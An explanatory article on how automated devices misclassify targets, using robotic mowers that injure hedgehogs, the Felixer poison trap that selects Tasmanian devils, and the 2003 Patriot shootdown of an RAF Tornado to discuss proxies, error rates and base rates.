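A robotic lawn mower works in a place that is much harder to close off. Hedgehogs come into gardens at night to feed, and some owners run their mowers after dark. The mower cuts whatever passes under it unless it detects an obstacle. Most models detect obstacles by touch. Some have a collision sensor, while others monitor the current in the wheel motors, which rises when something blocks the way. Another sensor stops the blades if something lifts the body of the mower. All of these sensors depend on how hard an object pushes back, so they are good at detecting trees but poor at detecting small animals.

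Hedgehog carers in several European countries suspected that mowers caused some of the cuts they were treating, but nobody had tested this systematically. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, drove 18 models into the carcasses of 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. The animals were divided into four weight classes, from juveniles that still depended on their mothers to large adults. The researchers tested each mower on one animal from each class in three positions: on its side with its back to the mower, on its side with its belly to the mower, and upright facing it. They ran 12 tests per mower and 216 in all. They started most of the mowers three metres away, so that they reached full speed before the collision, and scored the result on a scale.

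| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The mower turned away without touching the carcass |
| 1 | The mower nudged the carcass, detected it and turned away |
| 2 | The mower flipped or partly lifted the carcass, then turned away |
| 3 | The mower drove onto the carcass, but the blades did not break the skin |
| 4 | The mower drove onto the carcass and the blades injured it |
| A | The mower drove over a juvenile under 200 grams, which lay too low for the blades and had no visible injury |

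No test ended in category 0. Every mower had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, including models with ultrasonic sensors and one with a camera. The researchers also report that no model detected the juveniles under 200 grams. In 36 of the 54 tests on these juveniles, the mower passed over the animal without leaving a mark (category A). That outcome depended on blade height. The researchers had set every mower to its highest cut to protect the grass, and a lower cut might have harmed more of the juveniles.

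The paper's counts for individual models do not quite fit its statement about juveniles. The Gardena Sileno Life has ten results outside category A, all in category 1 or 2, but only nine of its tests used animals over 200 grams. At least one juvenile must therefore have been placed in a category that the researchers define by detection. Perhaps the mower bumped into it and turned away for some other reason. This small exception does not change the general finding that juveniles are too light for the mowers' proxy.

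In the 180 tests that did not end in category A, the blades injured the carcass 45 times. The injuries ranged from punctures about a centimetre across to amputations, disembowelments and a partial decapitation. The researchers put them all in one category because the outcome could depend on incidental factors, such as how soft the soil was, how high the grass was and how the hedgehog ended up under the mower. They also note that even a small wound can kill a hedgehog if it becomes infected. One model, the Sileno Life, never drove onto a carcass outside category A, while another, the Honda Miimo HRM 3000, drove onto all nine and injured eight.

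### A second round, and the case for fifty trials

The same team ran further tests in 2023, partly to help design an official safety test (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, 2023). They wanted a label that would tell shoppers which mowers are safe for hedgehogs. They tested 19 models, 17 of them at the headquarters of the mower manufacturer Husqvarna. This time they used only carcasses of 250 to 600 grams, the size of young hedgehogs that have recently left their mothers, because that group had given the most varied results. They placed the carcasses in six positions on a coconut mat, already used in European mower safety tests, and set the blades to the height recommended for each product.

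In one run, a mower turned away before it reached the carcass, the only category 0 result in either study. When the researchers repeated the test, the same mower drove onto the carcass. They suspect that in the first run it had detected something larger in the background, such as the camera filming it. If they had stopped after one run, they would have concluded that the mower could detect the carcass, which it probably couldn't.

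Ten or so runs per mower are also too few to estimate its injury rate precisely. If a mower injures a quarter of the hedgehogs it hits, the standard formula for a proportion gives a margin of error of about 27 percentage points in either direction for ten runs. Fifty runs reduce the margin to 12 points, and 150 runs reduce it to 7. A mower that injures no hedgehogs in ten independent runs could still have a true injury rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

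Rasmussen and colleagues used a simulation to choose the number of trials per mower. They based it on the injury rates they had estimated for 15 of the mower models, leaving out four that had injured too few carcasses for an estimate, and on the effects of the animal's height and position. They generated 250 artificial data sets for each of five sample sizes, from 25 to 150 trials per mower. The uncertainty shrank quickly up to about 50 trials and more slowly after that. Fifty is a compromise between precision and effort, and a regulator who wanted more precise estimates could reasonably ask for more trials.

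They propose rounding the number up to 60 trials for each of two hedgehog dummies, with 20 trials in each of three positions. A mower would fail if it injured a dummy even once, and it would earn the label only if every result fell in categories 0 to 2. A mower that injured one hedgehog in a hundred would still complete all 120 trials without an injury about 30% of the time.

The dummies come in two sizes because carcass size affected the results. The probability of injury rose with height up to about 7 centimetres and then fell. A likely explanation is that the smallest animals fit under the blades and the largest push back hard enough for the mower to detect them. The smaller dummy is 7 centimetres high, so it represents the animals at greatest risk.

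However, neither dummy represents a juvenile under 200 grams, so a mower could earn the label without being tested on the animals that the 2021 models failed to detect. The potato sorter similarly passed its tests without being tested on a hand. There are arguments for leaving these juveniles out. Reports from the public suggest that litters tend to stay in the nest during ordinary garden work, and an orphan that wanders onto a lawn is unlikely to survive anyway.

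None of the 19 mowers had a camera, so the second study does not show how well a mower with image recognition would do. The researchers were encouraged that the newer models generally did less harm than the older ones.

### Live animals and unknown encounters

A carcass does not run away, tighten its muscles or raise its spines, although the researchers found no clear difference between frozen carcasses and softer, thawed ones. They had only 12 tests on frozen animals, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

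A live hedgehog could often escape, because it can run at up to 50 metres a minute, according to the 2021 paper, while the top speed of Husqvarna's mowers ranges from 21 to 39 metres a minute depending on the model. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested how hedgehogs react by putting 50 rehabilitated animals in front of a mower with its blades removed. A member of staff held the mower on a rope, and it stopped a metre from the first ten hedgehogs and half a metre from the rest. The hedgehogs took up seven positions and were generally more cautious the second time they met the mower.

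The most common response, at 43%, was to stand upright with the snout tucked in. The researchers had placed each hedgehog in that position at the start, so some may have just stayed as they were. A carer stood beside the hedgehog during each test, which may have affected its behaviour. The experiment also could not show what a hedgehog does once the mower is less than half a metre away.

Nobody knows how often robotic mowers encounter hedgehogs, and Rasmussen and colleagues say in their 2021 paper that they cannot comment on the likelihood. Counting injured animals at rescue centres would not give the answer, because hedgehogs hide when they are hurt and many probably die unseen. The tests show how dangerous a collision with a particular mower can be, but not how many hedgehogs mowers kill or whether this contributes to the species' decline. The researchers advise mowing only in daylight,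 after checking the lawn. This would reduce the number of encounters, though hedgehogs are sometimes out during the day.

### Blades that give way

Some mowers did much less damage than others even when they failed to detect the hedgehog. Five of the 18 models in the 2021 study had fixed blades, which are always exposed. The other 13 had pivoting blades, which fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass. Pivoting blades fold whether they hit a stone, a toy or a hedgehog, so the mower doesn't have to identify the object.

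In all tests outside category A, fixed blades injured the carcass in 27 of 50 tests (54%) and pivoting blades in 18 of 130 (14%). Part of this gap comes from detection, because the mowers with fixed blades were also more likely to drive onto a hedgehog. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that the more powerful motors these mowers need make them harder to control and less sensitive to a collision. The blade's own effect is easier to see in tests where detection had already failed.

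| Blades | Tests | Mower drove onto the carcass | Blades injured it | Injuries as a share of carcasses driven onto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50 | 36 | 27 | 75% |
| Pivoting | 130 | 37 | 18 | 49% |

Once a mower was on top of a hedgehog, pivoting blades injured it about half the time, compared with three quarters of the time for fixed blades. The benefit is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but it did not depend on the mower recognising anything.

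Two other features were associated with fewer injuries. Mowers with a skid plate, which shields the blades from hard objects, injured 1 carcass in 38 tests, compared with 44 in 142 for mowers without one. Mowers with front-wheel drive injured 1 in 29, compared with 44 in 151 for those with rear-wheel drive. These figures are hard to interpret because every model with either feature also had pivoting blades. All four models with skid plates were also Husqvarnas, so something else about Husqvarna's design may explain their lower injury rate. Among mowers with pivoting blades, those with rear-wheel drive injured 17 carcasses in 101 tests, so front-wheel drive still looks better, but only three models had it.

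Some models also do not fit the pattern. The Stiga Autoclip 530 SG, which has fixed blades, drove onto all nine of its carcasses outside category A but injured only two. The Honda HRM 3000, which has pivoting blades, also drove onto all nine and injured eight. A fixed blade that stops in time can do less harm than a pivoting one that keeps spinning. The researchers think the mowers' reaction speed may have affected the results, but they could not test how quickly each one reacts when something lifts its body.

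The 2023 study found no significant effect for blade type, skid plates or any other technical feature. This weakens the earlier result, because the 2021 analysis treated every test as independent, although tests on the same mower tend to give similar results. The later analysis allowed for differences between models, but it could hardly have detected an effect of blade type, because it used only the 2023 tests, in which just 2 of the 19 models had fixed blades. The estimate still favoured front-wheel drive, with the odds of injury about 3.6 times as high for rear-wheel drive, but it was too uncertain to rule out chance. Folding blades probably reduce injuries, for a simple mechanical reason, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

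Factories apply the same idea in collaborative robots, which can work next to people without a fence. One common design limits the arm's speed and force so that a collision is unlikely to injure someone. The arm stops or yields when it meets too much resistance, whether it has touched a person or a crate.

Gentler machines can do less work. Rasmussen and colleagues describe pivoting blades as "low energy" and fixed ones as "heavy duty", and an arm gentle enough to bump into people safely cannot swing a heavy box at speed. A plant that must stack heavy boxes quickly will usually choose a stronger arm and a fence, and somebody must then lock or slow the arm before an inspector goes in.

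## A poison-spraying cat trap that also picked out Tasmanian devils

The Felixer, an Australian device for killing feral cats and red foxes, is a box that stands beside a track. It measures an animal from a distance before acting, whereas a robotic mower has to bump into a hedgehog to detect it. When an animal with roughly the size, shape and speed of a cat or fox walks past, the Felixer fires a sticky gel onto its flank without a person approving the shot. The gel contains the poison 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate), which a cat swallows when it licks its fur clean.

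Feral cats have contributed to most of the 30 extinctions of native mammals since Europeans settled Australia, according to *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022). Cats prefer live prey, so they often ignore poisoned meat, and other animals eat it instead. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) cites a study at the same site in which foxes and wild dogs took none of the baits laid for them, while birds carried off 57.5%. A meat bait in effect selects any animal that eats it, which is a far broader rule than the Felixer's.

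### Four laser beams

*Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming “Trap”* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes the Felixer's firing rule. The device sends out four infrared laser beams in a diamond pattern, each of which measures the distance to whatever interrupts it. The two beams side by side in the middle are activation beams, and an animal has to break both at once to trigger a shot. The beams above and below are blocking beams, which prevent a shot.

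| Condition | How the beams check it | What it should exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Body higher than 230 mm | The animal reaches the activation beams | Rodents, small birds |
| Body lower than 460 mm | The animal passes under the top blocking beam | People, livestock, standing kangaroos |
| Body longer than 250 mm | The animal breaks both activation beams at once | Short animals |
| Belly more than 60 mm off the ground | The belly clears the bottom blocking beam | Koalas, wombats, possums |
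| Walking speed of a cat or fox | The animal breaks the beams for neither too short nor too long a time | Hopping wallabies, animals standing about |
| Side-on to the device | The animal breaks both activation beams at distances within 300 mm of each other | Animals walking towards or away from the box |

A walking cat's legs briefly block the bottom beam, so a blocked bottom beam stops the device from firing only if it stays blocked for longer than that. If an animal breaks the top beam, the Felixer shuts down for about 60 seconds in case a tall animal then crouches. The angle condition, unlike the others, is there to make the gel land on the animal's side, where a cat will get a full dose.

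These conditions are all proxies for being a cat. Anything of about the right dimensions that walks at about the right pace meets them, since none of them tests for whiskers, ears or fur.

The beams also cannot distinguish a feral cat from a pet, because a laser cannot measure whether a cat has a home, just as a landmine's pressure plate cannot measure whether someone is a soldier. Read and colleagues kept pets out of the trials by placing Felixers at least 5 kilometres from any residence. They also described a wireless collar tag, then in development, that would disable a nearby Felixer. The tags would work as a list of exceptions, protecting only animals whose owners had fitted one.

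The Felixer takes about a fifth of a second to classify an animal and trigger the shot. If a person took two seconds to approve each shot, a cat walking at 5 kilometres an hour would move nearly 3 metres in that time. People use the Felixer's photographs to correct its settings, but in normal operation they see a photograph only after the device has fired or held fire.

### What walked past in South Australia

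Read and colleagues tested the rule at five sites in South Australia. The device selected all five foxes it detected and 82% of 66 feral cats. It selected none of the 269 people, 226 vehicles or 95 brush-tailed possums. But it selected 11 of 62 poultry, 21 of 218 tammar wallabies, 8 of 189 kangaroos and 2 of 25 dogs. These false positives harmed no animals because they occurred in photo-only mode, in which the Felixer takes a picture but does not fire.

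The beam logs showed why the device made these errors. One of the two dogs was a small pug with the proportions of a cat. The beams measured it correctly and it met every condition, so this was a specification error. Most of the wallabies, by contrast, walked past a single Felixer where a rock at the far end of the detection area blocked the bottom beam. That beam would otherwise have prevented the shots, so clearing the ground would have solved the problem. The other dog and some of the kangaroos had crouched below the top beam.

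The ground also caused five of the twelve false negatives, in which cats passed a Felixer whose bottom beam was hitting a slope. Six other cats walked past at too sharp an angle, and one was too small to break both activation beams together. Read and colleagues planned to make the bottom beam adjustable up to 87 millimetres, which they expected to exclude most large walking birds and wallabies. They also planned to narrow the range of permitted speeds.

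Moseby, McGregor and Read ran the next trial, using an improved model with live poison, and reported it in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (2020). They placed 20 Felixers in a fenced paddock of 26 square kilometres for six weeks. They had decided that the device should fire at more than 60% of passing cats and fewer than 5% of non-targets. It fired at 33 of 43 cats (77%) and at none of 1,024 non-targets. The number of cats in the paddock fell from about 48 to 17.

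The count of zero is less impressive once the 1,024 passes are broken down. Birds made up 358 of them, and two Felixers recorded 78% of these, mostly small species that repeatedly stood in front of the device. Another 246 were events the team could not classify, 201 were vehicles, 165 were burrowing bettongs (a small hopping marsupial) and 30 were people. Rabbits, rodents, goannas and a single bilby accounted for the remaining 24. The list contains no poultry, wallabies, kangaroos or dogs, the animals that the 2019 device had wrongly selected. The result provides very little evidence about animals that resemble cats. It is reassuring about bettongs, although zero errors in 165 passes does not prove that the device would never select one.

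### A desert record of 99.93%

Pedler and colleagues ran up to nine Felixers for 30 months in the Strzelecki Desert, in far north-west New South Wales. The devices recorded 17,425 events and fired 304 times, at 292 cats, one fox and 11 non-targets. Nine of the 11 were kangaroos moving slowly on all fours. The other two were a greater bilby (a long-eared burrowing marsupial) and a tumbleweed in a dust storm.

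The trial's main figure was a specificity of 99.93%, meaning the devices left alone 99.93% of the things they should have. About 70% of those things were rodents, vehicles, or debris and moving plants, nearly all of which fall well outside the rule. Someone deciding whether to install a Felixer would learn more from the share of its shots that went to the wrong target, which was 11 in 304, or 3.6%. That is still very low compared with poisoned meat.

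The devices were less successful with cats, firing on only 292 of 1,144 passes (26%). Much of this low rate came from a deliberate choice of setting. The Felixer has a "conservative" setting, with stricter conditions on height, speed and leg movement, and a looser "standard" one. New South Wales's parks service allowed only the conservative setting for the first 24 months. *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two settings in the jarrah forests of Western Australia.

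| Trial and setting | Cat passes fired on | Non-targets selected |
|---|---|---|
| Strzelecki Desert, conservative | 20–23% | 4 of 979 kangaroo passes |
| Strzelecki Desert, standard | 40–43% | 5 of 222 kangaroo passes |
| Western Australia, conservative | 31% | 1 of 4,296 detections of all kinds |
| Western Australia, standard | 42% | 28 of 3,733 detections of all kinds |

With the looser setting, the trap caught more cats and made more mistakes in both places, just as the potato sorter did with a lower cut-off. In the desert, the share of cats fired on roughly doubled, and the error rate for kangaroos rose from 0.4% to 2.3%. Eighteen of the animals wrongly selected in Western Australia were woylies, a critically endangered species of bettong. Wayne and colleagues judge, however, that one cartridge would not kill an adult woylie.

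The desert result was much lower than the 82% from 2019. Pedler and colleagues attribute this to the manufacturer's software, which had adopted stricter targeting criteria since the early trials. Wayne and colleagues found another possible cause. Their Felixers selected 52% of cats in photo-only mode on the conservative setting, but 31% with live poison. They are not certain why, but a cat that fits the rule well can count as a success every night in photo-only mode, whereas with live poison it usually counts only once. However, the 77% in the fenced paddock also came from live poison, so the software probably explains more of the decline.

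Failing to fire at a cat matters less if the cat comes back. At 26% per pass, a Felixer has a 77% chance of firing at least once at a cat that walks by five times if each pass is independent of the others, but often it is not. When a small cat got into a fenced reserve at the desert site, Felixers photographed it six times and fired only on the seventh pass, perhaps because the beams were too high for it. A failed shot can also teach a cat to stay away. On 18 occasions staff had loaded too few cartridges, so the device made a loud noise and fired nothing. One of these cats wore a tracking collar, which showed that it lived near Felixers for another nine months, but no Felixer photographed it again.

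### The quoll and the devil

Tasmania has several native predators about the size of a cat. Before anyone used live poison there, Rickards and colleagues ran Felixers in photo-only mode at nine field sites and two wildlife parks, and added data from a reserve in New South Wales. They were particularly concerned about quolls, which are spotted, meat-eating marsupials. The spotted-tailed quoll weighs about as much as a cat and lives in similar places, so it seemed the most likely to be mistaken for one.

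The Felixers selected spotted-tailed quolls on one of 507 passes and the smaller eastern quoll on none of 154. But they selected Tasmanian devils on 23.10% of 528 passes. They selected cats on about 48% of passes (elsewhere the paper gives 46.8%), so they were only about twice as likely to select a passing cat as a passing devil.

Quolls were safe mainly because of their short legs. A spotted-tailed quoll has shorter legs than a cat of the same weight, so its body hangs low enough to break the bottom blocking beam. An eastern quoll is so small that it probably breaks the bottom beam and only one of the activation beams. Quolls were also running in most of the photographs, with their front and back legs bunched together or stretched far apart off the ground, whereas cats were usually walking. A devil is close to a cat in size, body shape and gait, which are the features the rule measures.

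Most people could tell a devil from a cat by its heavy head and black coat, but the beams cannot detect either feature. The researchers had reasonably chosen the quoll as a likely lookalike because of its size, shape and habitat, and only by testing it did they discover that its short legs were decisive. They also cite an unpublished trial in New South Wales that supports the result for spotted-tailed quolls, with no selections in more than 4,000 passes.

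The wombat result is weaker but still worrying. Read and colleagues had included the bottom beam partly to exclude wombats, yet the Tasmanian devices selected them on three of 25 passes (12%). With so few passes, the true rate could be much lower or higher.

The test provides limited evidence about devils. Some of the 528 passes came from captive animals, which the team used to collect many passes quickly, and repeated passes by one animal provide less information than passes by different animals. The team also used the conservative setting for only a week and recorded very few passes in that time, so the trial cannot show whether that setting would have spared more devils.

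### How much poison a devil can survive

An animal sprayed by mistake dies only if it swallows enough poison. Each cartridge now holds 8 milligrams of 1080. For devils, the LD50 (the dose that kills half the animals that take it) is 4.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so one full cartridge is the LD50 for a devil weighing 1.9 kilograms. For an adult weighing 8 kilograms, the LD50 is 33.6 milligrams, or more than four cartridges.

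Young devils leave their mothers at around 2.5 kilograms. A full cartridge gives a devil of that size about three quarters of the LD50, so it would probably survive one shot but might well die after two. The 2019 Felixer used 12 milligrams, which exceeds the LD50 for a devil that size. The maker was able to lower the dose because an average feral cat of 4.2 kilograms has an LD50 of only about 1.7 milligrams.

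Many Australian animals tolerate 1080 because native plants contain a form of it, which limits the harm when a device selects the wrong animal. But tolerance varies greatly between species. Rickards and colleagues give an LD50 of 0.29 milligrams per kilogram for eastern grey kangaroos, so one cartridge could kill an animal of about 28 kilograms. The devices selected these kangaroos on 3 of 45 passes.

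Read and colleagues wrote that wallabies and kangaroos would come to no harm, partly because of their low sensitivity to 1080. Their table of lethal doses contradicts this for tammar wallabies, one of the animals the 2019 device most often selected in error. The LD50 listed for a 6-kilogram tammar is less than a third of the poison in a cartridge. However, Wayne and colleagues consider the tammars in their part of Western Australia safe from an 8-milligram dose. An animal with low tolerance is safe only if it doesn't lick off much of the gel. Wallabies groom less than cats, but Rickards and colleagues say the grooming of non-target animals still needs study.

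A dose too small to kill a devil can still cause seizures, retching and lethargy. These symptoms usually pass within a day, but a devil that cannot coordinate its movements is more likely to be hit by a car or lose a fight with another devil.

### Wrong shots depend on the neighbours

The 23% figure is the chance of a shot once a devil has walked past. As with the potatoes and stones, the share of wrong shots also depends on how common each kind is. If *r* is the number of devil passes for every cat pass, then

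share of shots that hit devils = 0.231*r* / (0.231*r* + 0.481).

The table applies this formula to a period in which 100 cats pass the device.

| Devil passes | Shots at cats | Shots at devils | Share of shots that hit devils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 48 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 48 | 23 | 32% |
| 200 | 48 | 46 | 49% |
| 500 | 48 | 116 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 231 | 83% |

If devils passed the trap five times as often as cats, about 71% of the shots would hit devils. These figures assume that the selection rates from the Tasmanian test hold everywhere and that the shots do not change how often either animal passes.

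A common non-target barely worsens these figures if it rarely satisfies the rule. Kangaroos and their relatives passed the Strzelecki Felixers more often than cats did, but they received only nine shots because the device selected fewer than 1% of them.

A device can have high specificity even when many of its shots hit the wrong target. Suppose the 528 Tasmanian devil passes had happened in the Strzelecki Desert, among all the mice and vehicles, and the device had selected devils at the same rate, firing on 122 of those passes. Specificity would have fallen only from 99.93% to 99.2%, but the share of shots that hit the wrong target would have risen from 3.6% to 31%.

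The simplest remedy is to use the Felixer where no devils live, and Rickards and colleagues recommend considering it for devil-free islands. Cradle Coast Authority's *Community action for King Island Scrubtit and King Island Brown Thornbill protection* describes a project already under way on Tasmania's King Island, with four Felixers there from April 2024. Switching the devices off when young devils start to roam would help less, because a contagious facial cancer has led female devils to breed younger and at less predictable times, so small devils are now active for more of the year.

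### Replacing measurements with pictures

The rule also failed in other places outside the desert. The anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith (2025), in *The bush turkey among the cats*, followed rangers and ecologists as they worked with the device. She reports that Felixers moved to places such as Kangaroo Island and the rainforests of Queensland fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. The bottom beam was supposed to exclude koalas, among other animals. She gives no counts, so her account doesn't show how often these errors happened.

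The maker responded by adding a camera with image-recognition software. In the Strzelecki Desert, the new model fired on 43.9% of 123 cat passes, about the same as the standard laser setting, and at no non-targets in 601 nights. The lack of wrong shots is promising but weak evidence that the camera reduces errors, because the older models would typically have made only one or two there over the same number of nights.

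A camera can use features that the beams miss, such as a devil's head and coat, but its decisions are harder to predict. Engineers can measure an animal's legs to work out whether the lasers will classify it as a target, but with a system that has learned from pictures, they have to show it the animal and see what happens. Earlier test results for quolls may not apply to the new system either. If the trap sprays only when both the beams and the camera identify a target, quolls remain as safe as before. If the camera alone decides, a quoll's short legs no longer protect it, and engineers have to test quolls again. Rickards and colleagues therefore advise testing the new technology on devils and other non-target species.

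Reardon-Smith found that users generally run the device in camera-only mode for several months at each new site and load the poison only once it stops selecting the wrong animals. This lets them check which animals it would have sprayed without harming any. But they see only the animals that pass during those months, so a species that arrives the next season goes untested. Many users had expected a finished product. "Everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm," a national parks employee told her. The lasers also need attention. She watched one ranger scrape the rainforest floor with a shovel until it was perfectly level, and he had started standing the unit on artificial grass to keep mud off the sensors.

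Felixers are still barred from mainland Tasmania, according to Cradle Coast Authority's *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat*. The project runs from 2024 to 2026 at Woolnorth, in the north-west, and on Maria Island, with Australian government funding. It aims to train the camera software to recognise devils as non-targets, so that the restrictions might be lifted. The project page lists no results yet. Even if the training works, it will only add devils to a list of exceptions and will not address wombats.

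Much of the published evidence comes from people close to the product. John Read, the lead author of the 2019 paper, is the chief executive of Thylation R&D, which develops and sells Felixers, and he co-wrote the 2020, 2022 and 2024 studies. The 2019 paper states that Ecological Horizons, a company he works with, invented the device and holds the patent. The 2020 paper declares no conflict of interest, although its acknowledgements say that Read directed the manufacture of the traps. His involvement did not keep the devil result out of print, and the researchers in the desert reported plenty of technical faults. Still, it is useful that Wayne and colleagues, who work for a Western Australian government department and a regional conservation group, also found few wrong shots and many missed cats. (Read reviewed their report but is not one of its authors.)

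The same department has since tested the camera model in the south-west forests for just over 12 months across 2025 and 2026. Manda Page, who heads South West NRM, the conservation group that supported the work, writes in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that cat activity fell where the devices were in use. Her article also credits the earlier trial with cutting cat activity by up to 49%, which was the best of four results. The worst was a 4% increase, and only one of the four areas had a significant fall in cat detections compared with a similar area without Felixers. The department is still analysing the new data, and Page gives no figures for how many cats the camera model missed or how many other animals it sprayed.

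## The Patriot missile battery that shot down a British aircraft in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system classifies objects partly by how they move, as the Felixer does. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which two soldiers run the system. The computer follows each object the radar detects and assigns it a class, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions, so a Patriot radar is an obvious target for them. Unlike the Felixer's users, a Patriot crew can see the class on a screen before the system fires. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile and fired at what was actually a Royal Air Force Tornado with two men on board.

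### The descent towards Ali Al Salem

The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Before the engines started, ground crew checked its Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, a transponder that answers coded radio queries so that friendly forces know not to shoot. On the way back, the airmen checked that the IFF switches were in the right positions. They followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base, and the pilot had just begun his descent.

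The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When their radar picked up the Tornado, the computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track met every condition for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew launched. Their missile hit the aircraft at 2:48 a.m. local time, at an altitude of 17,938 feet. Both airmen died instantly, and neither had begun to eject. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

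The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the ministry. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the accident for the Army, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Neither source explains how the interval was measured, and the two figures may start from different moments. Two people have time to question a symbol on a screen if they have a minute, but can do little more than accept it in ten seconds.

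Waiting to fire would probably have saved the Tornado. The aircraft fitted the rule for only part of its descent, and the board of inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. Similarly, a kangaroo fits the Felixer's rule only while it is on all fours.

### What the computer counted as a missile

The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they were based on the many models available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began to descend. The board wanted much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq.

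The ministry did not publish the speeds and angles involved, but an invented example shows how a rule based on real missiles can match an aircraft that resembles none of them. Suppose one missile flies at 200 to 300 metres a second and dives at 20 to 30 degrees, while another flies at 600 to 900 metres a second and descends at 2 to 10 degrees. A programmer writing a single rule for both might accept any speed from 200 to 900 metres a second and any angle from 2 to 30 degrees. A jet descending at 3 degrees and 230 metres a second matches neither missile, but it satisfies the rule. Adding more models can only widen the ranges. Patriot's software may have combined its conditions differently, but any rule that covers every missile in the world will match more kinds of flight than a rule for one country's missiles.

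The equipment on the ground seems to have given correct readings of the Tornado. The radar tracked a real object as it descended, and the battery correctly registered that nothing had answered its query. The rule still selected a friendly aircraft, which makes this a specification error.

The missing reply was a particularly weak proxy for identifying a missile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to answer IFF queries. A working transponder protected an aircraft much as the Felixer's collar tag protects a pet cat.

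The computer's classification of a target also determined whether the crew were allowed to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, explained in its review of Patriot that the system had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Its role was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The crew could not have fired in self-defence if the screen had shown an unidentified aircraft, but the computer classified the Tornado as a missile, so the self-defence rule applied.

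### The case for a broad rule

A designer could have had good reasons for making the criteria broad. An anti-radiation missile that gets through may kill the battery's crew and destroy its radar, leaving nearby troops exposed to ballistic missiles. According to course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), failing to launch a Patriot could result in thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people.

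Suppose a crew cares only about the expected number of deaths. Let *p* be the probability that the track is a real missile, *M* the deaths if they fail to stop a real one, and *F* the deaths if they shoot down a friendly aircraft. Firing is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm would kill 10 people and a missed missile 1,000, the crew should fire at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a missile. Those figures suit a ballistic missile aimed at a crowded base. If an anti-radiation missile would kill 20 soldiers around a radar and a false alarm would kill two airmen in a jet, the threshold is about 9%, so the crew would still be right to fire if nine out of ten such tracks were friendly.

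The argument depends on how many real missiles there are. Anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The true value of *p* over Kuwait was therefore probably close to zero, and no plausible death toll would have justified the shot. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British".

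When Coyle spoke in April, the Iraqi air force had stayed on the ground for weeks, but the Patriot crew fired in the first days of the war and could not have been sure it would stay there. A list based on known Iraqi weapons would also have failed if Iraq had secretly bought a missile not on it. Still, the board's criticism of the generic criteria seems right. Engineers who write software for use in any war have to allow for many kinds of missiles, but the people who send a battery to a particular war know much more about who might attack it, and the generic criteria did not use that knowledge.

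The day after the Tornado was lost, an American anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot battery. The battery's radar had locked on to a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot, who took the battery for an enemy one, fired first. The missile disabled the battery without injuring anyone.

### Transponder, codes, radio links and training

The board named seven contributory factors besides the classification criteria.

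| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit |
| The battery's IFF procedures | Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used |
| Isolation of the battery | Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop the crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft |
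| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not taken the batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire into account |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

The Tornado's transponder may never have worked in flight. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had not reported a fault, but the published account does not say that the unit had logged this aircraft's IFF as working. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF failed, but the crew could not use it because they did not know that theirs had failed.

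Mode 1 might not have helped. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, worked throughout but received no reply. If the aircraft's whole transponder had lost power, it could not have answered in Mode 1 either. The board still concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely, perhaps because some power failures would disable only one mode.

The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from other units, though people still made the decision to fire. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

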